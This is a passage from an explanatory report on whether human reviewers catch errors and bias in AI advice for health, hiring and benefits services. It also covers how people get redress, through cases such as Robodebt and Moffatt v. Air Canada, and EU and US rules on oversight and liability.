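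The same figures show how well the physicians corrected CORA. CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those. They also ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. So the physicians made 128 errors after seeing CORA's answers, but would have made only 92 if they had accepted every one. A hospital that compared the physicians with and without CORA would correctly conclude that the tool works, but the physicians' review did not make the tool safer.

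This was a multiple-choice test without patients. A doctor in a clinic can examine a rash or ask another question, and so might catch an error that they would miss in a written case.

### When people trust wrong advice

Automation bias affects people even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial held in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

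Across all six cases, physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 points.

Experienced reviewers catch more errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings suggested by a simulated system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

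AI advice can have a much smaller effect on reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and switched to the AI's side of a decision threshold only 67 times. But 38 of those switches replaced a right judgement with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

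*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. Tao and colleagues ran a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients to see a specialist, and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received its reports and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors were not copying the reports, but they may have ignored them, so the result doesn't show that they would have caught an error.

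The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how often a committed expert follows bad advice. They may be more accurate for someone with little time who is approving answers on an unfamiliar subject, which is how many organisations would use a reviewer.

### When the advice is discriminatory

Reviewers may also have to notice when a system treats some people worse than others. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy.

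In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested human review with 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one racial group.

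Without AI, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the system recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, people favoured them 90% of the time, and when it recommended only non-white candidates, people favoured those 91% of the time. When the bias was milder, at levels the researchers had measured in real models, people's choices showed almost the same bias as the recommendations. Even among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, choices shifted by about 49 points in one of the extreme conditions, though by only four in the other.

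Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Most participants had little or no hiring experience. The qualified candidates were also so similar that participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, which would have made it easier to go along with.

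Professionals with money at stake were more independent, but they didn't remove the discrimination either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. Some had help from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned that relying on the second could lead them to discriminate.

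Participants followed the discriminatory system and the fair one equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the discriminatory system they favoured men, and with the fair one they treated men and women alike. Even with the fair system, though, Germans still tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they also rejected a lot of sound advice. The systems were simple prediction programs, not language models, but overseeing them is a similar task.

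A summary of the study by the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found better results among recruiters. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 recruiters achieved by searching without AI. These recruiters could then look for other candidates themselves, while Wilson's participants had to choose from a fixed list in four minutes.

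A person who reviews cases one at a time is unlikely to notice discrimination, however careful they are, because a single recommendation rarely looks discriminatory. A reviewer who sees a white candidate with a good résumé recommended for a job has no reason to object, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. The same is true of the care summaries that played down women's needs.

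### What makes review work

A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. Someone checking an answer about an appeal deadline should have the agency's notice and the current rule, because rereading the answer only shows whether it sounds plausible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task, but can increase it otherwise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to the software more as its answers become harder to verify.

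Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word beside each answer, but the CORA results suggest that citations can also mislead reviewers. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source did. The physicians judged which sources were supportive, so a persuasive case could have influenced both that judgement and their final answer. Citations were still useful overall, since CORA was right far more often when physicians found its sources supportive. Reviewers need to check both that the quoted passage exists and that it applies to the client.

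Another way to reduce over-reliance, also listed in *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. CORA's physicians did this and still gave up many right answers after seeing the AI's. This method also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task.

A warning about a particular answer may work better than general advice to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true gain could be from about one point to 14. The trial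 doesn't show which cue helped. A traffic light could also mislead if all the models made the same mistake, which is more likely for a county's rent rules than for a well-known disease.

Reviewers also need enough time to check the AI's answers and enough authority to correct them. The caseworkers in Gosciak's experiment spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question, with or without suggestions, which is too short to look up a rule. A manager who pays reviewers by the number of cases they close, or makes them justify corrections but not approvals, gives them a reason to approve wrong answers. The bankers and recruiters who wanted to know when they could overrule the AI made a reasonable request, and an organisation can answer it in writing before it starts using the AI.

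A reviewer has to read Somali to check the advice a Somali-speaking client receives. A reviewer who sees only an English translation can check whether the advice is sound, but not whether the client received the same advice. Nava found that its caseworkers improved the chatbot's multilingual help by adapting the language and cultural references for their clients. No study seems to have measured how much less often reviewers catch errors in a language they don't know well. If the difference is large, review will help English speakers most, even though the model makes more mistakes in Somali.

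An organisation can find out how good its reviewers are by planting known errors among the answers they check. It should plant omissions as well as false statements, include correct answers to measure how many the reviewers wrongly change, and remove the planted errors before anything reaches a client. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 26% to 55%. In the opening example, review starts to help at a catch rate of 45%, so 50 errors are too few to tell whether it does. About 200 would narrow the range to seven points either side of the measured rate. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the test will overstate the reviewers' catch rate.

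### Reviewing everything, a sample or the riskiest answers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for a person: approving each decision, stepping in on exceptions, and setting goals and reviewing overall results. Wu and colleagues expect medicine to move away from having a person approve each decision, because doctors can't keep checking every recommendation as the volume grows.

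The choice depends on how much time reviewers have. Suppose a service again gives 1,000 answers a week, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who spends six minutes on an answer corrects 80% of the wrong ones and spoils 1% of the right ones. A reviewer who rushes corrects 40% and spoils 5%. The service can afford 20 hours of review a week. These numbers are invented:

| | Answers checked | Hours | Errors left |
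|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything carefully | 1,000 | 100 | 29 |
| Check everything in a hurry | 1,000 | 20 | 105 |
| Check a random sample carefully | 200 | 20 | 86 |
| Check the riskiest answers carefully | 200 | 20 | 53 |

The last row assumes that the 200 riskiest answers contain 60 of the 100 errors. Careful review of everything leaves the fewest errors, but it takes five times as many hours as the service has. If managers insist on it without hiring anyone, the result is the second row, which is worse than no review. Checking only the riskiest answers prevents almost half of the errors in the same 20 hours.

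That result depends on how well the service identifies risk. If it sends answers to a reviewer only when the model's confidence is low, it will miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence. All 40 unchecked errors could be in answers to Somali speakers. It is safer to also escalate by subject and by what the person could lose, so that a reviewer sees every answer about an eviction, a benefit cut-off or immigration status, even when the model's confidence is high.

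Reviewing a random sample of answers prevents few errors directly, but it can reveal errors that the escalation rule misses and patterns across cases, such as lower scores for women. A sensible service would spend most of its review hours on the riskiest answers and the rest on a random sample from each language. A service that decides who loses a home may have to check every answer carefully. If it lacks the resources to do so, that is a good reason not to automate the decision.

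Software can do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's medical advice and found that review by another company's model raised scores by an average of 2.6 points more than self-review did. But adding a reviewer didn't always help, and the results depended heavily on whether a strong model went last. A second model may be more useful for choosing which answers a person should review than for approving them.

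This evidence mostly supports Green's doubts about human oversight, at least where reviewers are rushed, work outside their expertise or see only the model's answer. It doesn't show that review can't work, because few of these experiments gave reviewers the file, the rule, enough time and clear authority together. An organisation should measure what its own reviewers catch before using human review to justify releasing a less reliable system.

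### People who have no reviewer

Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home has to check the answer herself, and she probably asked because she didn't know the rule. In Gosciak's experiment, caseworkers with an average of four years' experience corrected fewer than one in five wrong suggestions on the questions where both right and wrong suggestions were available. A tenant facing her first eviction is unlikely to do better unless she has another source.

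A user could check a chatbot's answer by asking a second chatbot, searching an official website or calling a helpline. These checks work only if the second source is independent of the first and the user can understand it. Two chatbots, for example, may repeat the same outdated web page. Some people don't check at all, including half of those Jo and colleagues interviewed.

The company that runs a chatbot can review a sample of conversations and fix the faults it finds. This protects people who ask the same question later, but it doesn't help a tenant who has already acted on a wrong answer unless the company can reach her before her deadline passes.

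## Who answers for an error and how it is put right

Someone who has acted on a wrong answer needs redress, which means that somebody must correct the error and make up for the loss. The longer this takes, the more damage the error can do. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no language model, shows how slow redress can be even when a government has all the records and holds the money.

### Robodebt

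Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). From 2015, the department compared the income people had reported with tax office figures. The tax figures covered a whole year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the department spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

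Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. He then loses his job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Averaging the total over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if he earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. If that income would have cut his benefit by A$450 a fortnight, he gets a letter demanding A$5,850 that he doesn't owe. The method works for someone with the same wage all year but fails for people with casual or seasonal jobs.

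The man could clear the debt by proving what he had earned each fortnight, perhaps several years earlier. Many people couldn't do that. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Officials were supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers identifying them on their files often lapsed. Private debt collectors had an incentive to mention the ways the government could enforce payment. Some people appealed, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each win cancelled only that person's debt and the scheme continued.

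According to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept using income averaging until November 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation.

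Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. SBS reported that she advised against a separate compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and recommended higher welfare payments instead. One welfare group replied that victims still needed compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

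Much of this could happen with a language model. If an official letter contains a wrong figure, the recipient has to disprove it, whatever software produced the figure. An agency can also keep using a faulty system after losing repeated appeals, unless someone checks whether the same fault affected other people.

But Robodebt applied one formula to everyone, so lawyers could challenge the formula, and officials could later find every debt that depended on it. A language model may give two people different wrong answers, which makes a single challenge on behalf of everyone much harder. The Australian government also knew who had paid, because it had collected the money. If a chatbot fails to mention a deadline, there may be no letter or debt to record the error, and no list of the people who missed the deadline.

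### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

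Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada was negligent in making it.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

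Moffatt, who had no lawyer, won C$812.02 about 15 months after first asking for the refund. The award seems to be C$20 too low, because the decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each. Moffatt had unusually good evidence, including a screenshot of the reply and an email in which an airline employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words". The loss was also easy to calculate from the ticket prices.

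The decision doesn't bind other courts. In an exchange among legal scholars a few days later, Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which held people liable for their pre-programmed tools. The step may be smaller than it looks, because the chatbot may not have been a language model. Air Canada never explained how it worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out. No appeal court appears to have ruled on a similar claim by December 2026.

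### What a disclaimer does

A disclaimer could defeat a claim like Moffatt's by limiting the company's liability as part of a contract, or by making it unreasonable to rely on the answer. Rivers did not have to decide whether contract terms could protect Air Canada, because the airline cited its terms without giving him a copy. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wondered whether a clause limiting liability would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers of their tools' limitations.

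Warnings helped OpenAI in Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case that a trial court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the reply as fact. But the journalist hadn't believed the reply, and Walters hadn't shown any loss, so the ruling is a weak guide to what would happen if someone believed an answer and lost money.

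The MyCity case showed that a disclaimer doesn't help people who never see it, such as a tenant whose landlord follows the chatbot's advice. If the landlord locked the tenant out on that advice, the tenant could still take the landlord to court, because bad advice doesn't make a lockout legal. The disclaimer doesn't help anyone identify wrong answers either, because the same one appears beside every answer.

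### Machine translation in US health care

US health care providers have a more specific duty. The federal regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. A hospital that uses software to translate a consent form therefore has to pay a qualified translator to check it. The National Health Law Program (2024) notes that the regulations cover almost every organisation in the health care system.

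The duty was still in the federal code in July 2026 and appears to remain in force. A court struck down other parts of the same regulations in October 2025, but those concerned gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026).

KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes another change that could matter more. Under a new rule, the US health department no longer uses disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI, a civil rights law for organisations that receive federal money. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Unequal errors by language models usually fit this definition. A patient can still complain that nobody checked a translated form, because that duty comes from a different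 law. It will probably be harder to complain that a clinic's chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English.

The translation regulation doesn't require clinics to tell patients that software translated a document, and a patient who can't read the English version can't check the translation against it. Someone who discovers the problem can file a civil rights complaint with the department, normally within 180 days. The patient doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the clinic skipped a required review. But the department has no fixed deadline for finishing its investigation, and the clinic usually has to change its practice rather than compensate the patient.

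The regulation also fits language models poorly. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* finds it unclear whether the wider framework covers AI. The department describes machine translation as automated, text-based translation between languages, according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*. A chatbot that writes its answer directly in Spanish isn't translating an English text, so a clinic could argue that nobody has to review the answer.

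### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act goes further than the US rules, but most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. An organisation that uses such a system will have to:

- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
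- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

Before first using a system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services will also have to assess who could be harmed and how people can complain.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could buy another copy of an exempt system in 2029 and the duties still wouldn't apply.

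artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation, which lets people ask the organisation to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and the main elements of that decision. The right has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right now. An explanation doesn't reverse a decision or pay for a loss, but it could help someone win an appeal.

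Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that chatbot providers have clearly had a duty since August 2026 to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty helps the person typing the question, but not someone whose file a model has summarised. A chatbot that explains benefit rules without deciding claims may also fall outside the high-risk category.

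The July changes make it easier to look for unequal errors. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a wider legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. Organisations may use such data only when strictly necessary, and the new provision doesn't require them to check for bias.

### US federal agencies

US federal agencies already have similar duties under an April 2025 memo on "high-impact" AI from OMB, the White House budget office. According to National Law Review, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights, safety or similar interests. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, train the people who oversee it and offer a remedy or an appeal to anyone it affects. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements. They must also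 publish a yearly list of their AI systems and explain any waivers.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memo and a Biden administration memo to the same decade of advocacy by campaigners, companies and academics. The basic approach has therefore survived a change of president.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassifying a system may be correct, but it can also free an agency from the requirements without making anyone safer.

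The published list can show a person that an agency uses AI, but not whether it used AI in her case. Each agency's appeal process determines what she must prove and how long the appeal takes. The memo is an instruction to agencies, so it doesn't give her a right to sue. It also doesn't bind the states, which run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment benefits, so it doesn't cover most of the benefit decisions that matter to poor Americans.

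### One claimant and two chatbots

Suppose a woman called Rosa gets $290 a month in SNAP benefits. She asks a chatbot when her renewal form is due, and it answers 30 June. The real deadline is 15 June. Her benefits stop, and getting them back takes three months, so she loses $870.

If the chatbot belongs to the state agency, US law makes it difficult for Rosa to hold the agency to the chatbot's answer. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against a retired Navy welder who had lost six months of a disability pension after a Navy employee gave him an out-of-date limit on how much he could earn. The Court held that wrong advice cannot entitle someone to federal money that the law doesn't authorise. State law varies, but Rosa's best argument may be that the chatbot's answer gave her a good reason for sending the form late.

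If the chatbot belongs to a private company, the agency has made no mistake. Rosa would have to claim against the company, and her case would be weaker than Moffatt's. Air Canada sold the tickets and set the policy that its chatbot got wrong, whereas a free general-purpose chatbot would be describing someone else's rules. A company that charged Rosa for help with her benefits would be easier to hold responsible.

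| | State agency's chatbot | Private company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Where she takes her case | A benefits hearing | Usually a small claims court |
| What she must prove | The chatbot gave the wrong date, and this excuses the late form | Something like the five points in Moffatt |
| Main obstacle | Wrong advice often doesn't bind a government | The disclaimer, and doubt about whether the company owed her a duty |
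| What she could win | The missing benefits | Damages |
| Time | Federal rules give states 60 days to decide a SNAP appeal | About 15 months in Moffatt's case |

Rosa needs a record of the conversation in both cases. If she didn't keep one, the agency or company may have it, unless it deletes chats quickly, as New York's policy required. She might not discover the error until her July payment doesn't arrive.

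The agency could make this much easier by adopting a rule in advance that it will accept any late form if its own chatbot gave the wrong date, and will search its logs for other people who got the same answer. Rosa wouldn't have to prove negligence, and people who never complained would get their benefits back too. In Australia, tribunal rulings did not lead to this kind of search until the courts became involved.

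### Would strict duties cost people the service?

Providers might respond to strict liability by refusing to answer. Suppose a company earns two cents from an answer about a benefits appeal, 5% of such answers are wrong, and each wrong one costs the user $600. If the company had to cover every loss, it would expect to pay $30 per answer, so it would stop answering. But if the answers are worth an average of $100 to people who have nobody else to ask, those people are better off with the chatbot despite its errors.

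More generally, let p be the chance of an error, L the loss it causes, s the share of the loss that the provider pays, g what the provider earns from an answer and b the answer's average benefit to the user before subtracting losses from errors. Then

the provider gains by answering if g > s × p × L

the user gains from the answer if b > p × L

The provider doesn't receive b, so a high s can make it withdraw answers that help people on average. The EU gave a related reason for postponing its duties for high-risk AI systems. It said that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly.

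One reply is that few of these duties make anyone pay for every error. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless, so a company that tests its chatbot and fixes reported faults should have a better defence. Also, most people who lose money never claim. Suppose 100 people lose $870 each, half of them discover the error, 20 of those still have a record of the conversation, five sue and three win. The company would then pay $2,610 of the $87,000 lost, or 3%.

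Even at 3%, the expected bill in the earlier example would be 90 cents instead of $30, which is still 45 times what the company earns from the answer. Making companies pay for losses caused by their free general-purpose chatbots could therefore lead to more refusals or broader disclaimers, even if very few people sued.

The objection is much weaker for a benefits agency. If it restores Rosa's $870, it is paying what she would have received anyway, plus the cost of handling her case. The agency also saves staff time whenever the chatbot answers correctly, so it has a reason to keep the service running. No study seems to have measured whether duties like these make organisations withdraw useful services. FedScoop's reporting suggests some will relabel their systems instead.

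The harm from withdrawing a system also depends on what the system does. Shutting down a chatbot that explains how to appeal will leave some people with nobody to ask, but shutting down a system that sends out debt notices, as Australia eventually did, spares people false ones. Strict duties are therefore easier to justify for systems that take something away from people than for those that only give them information.
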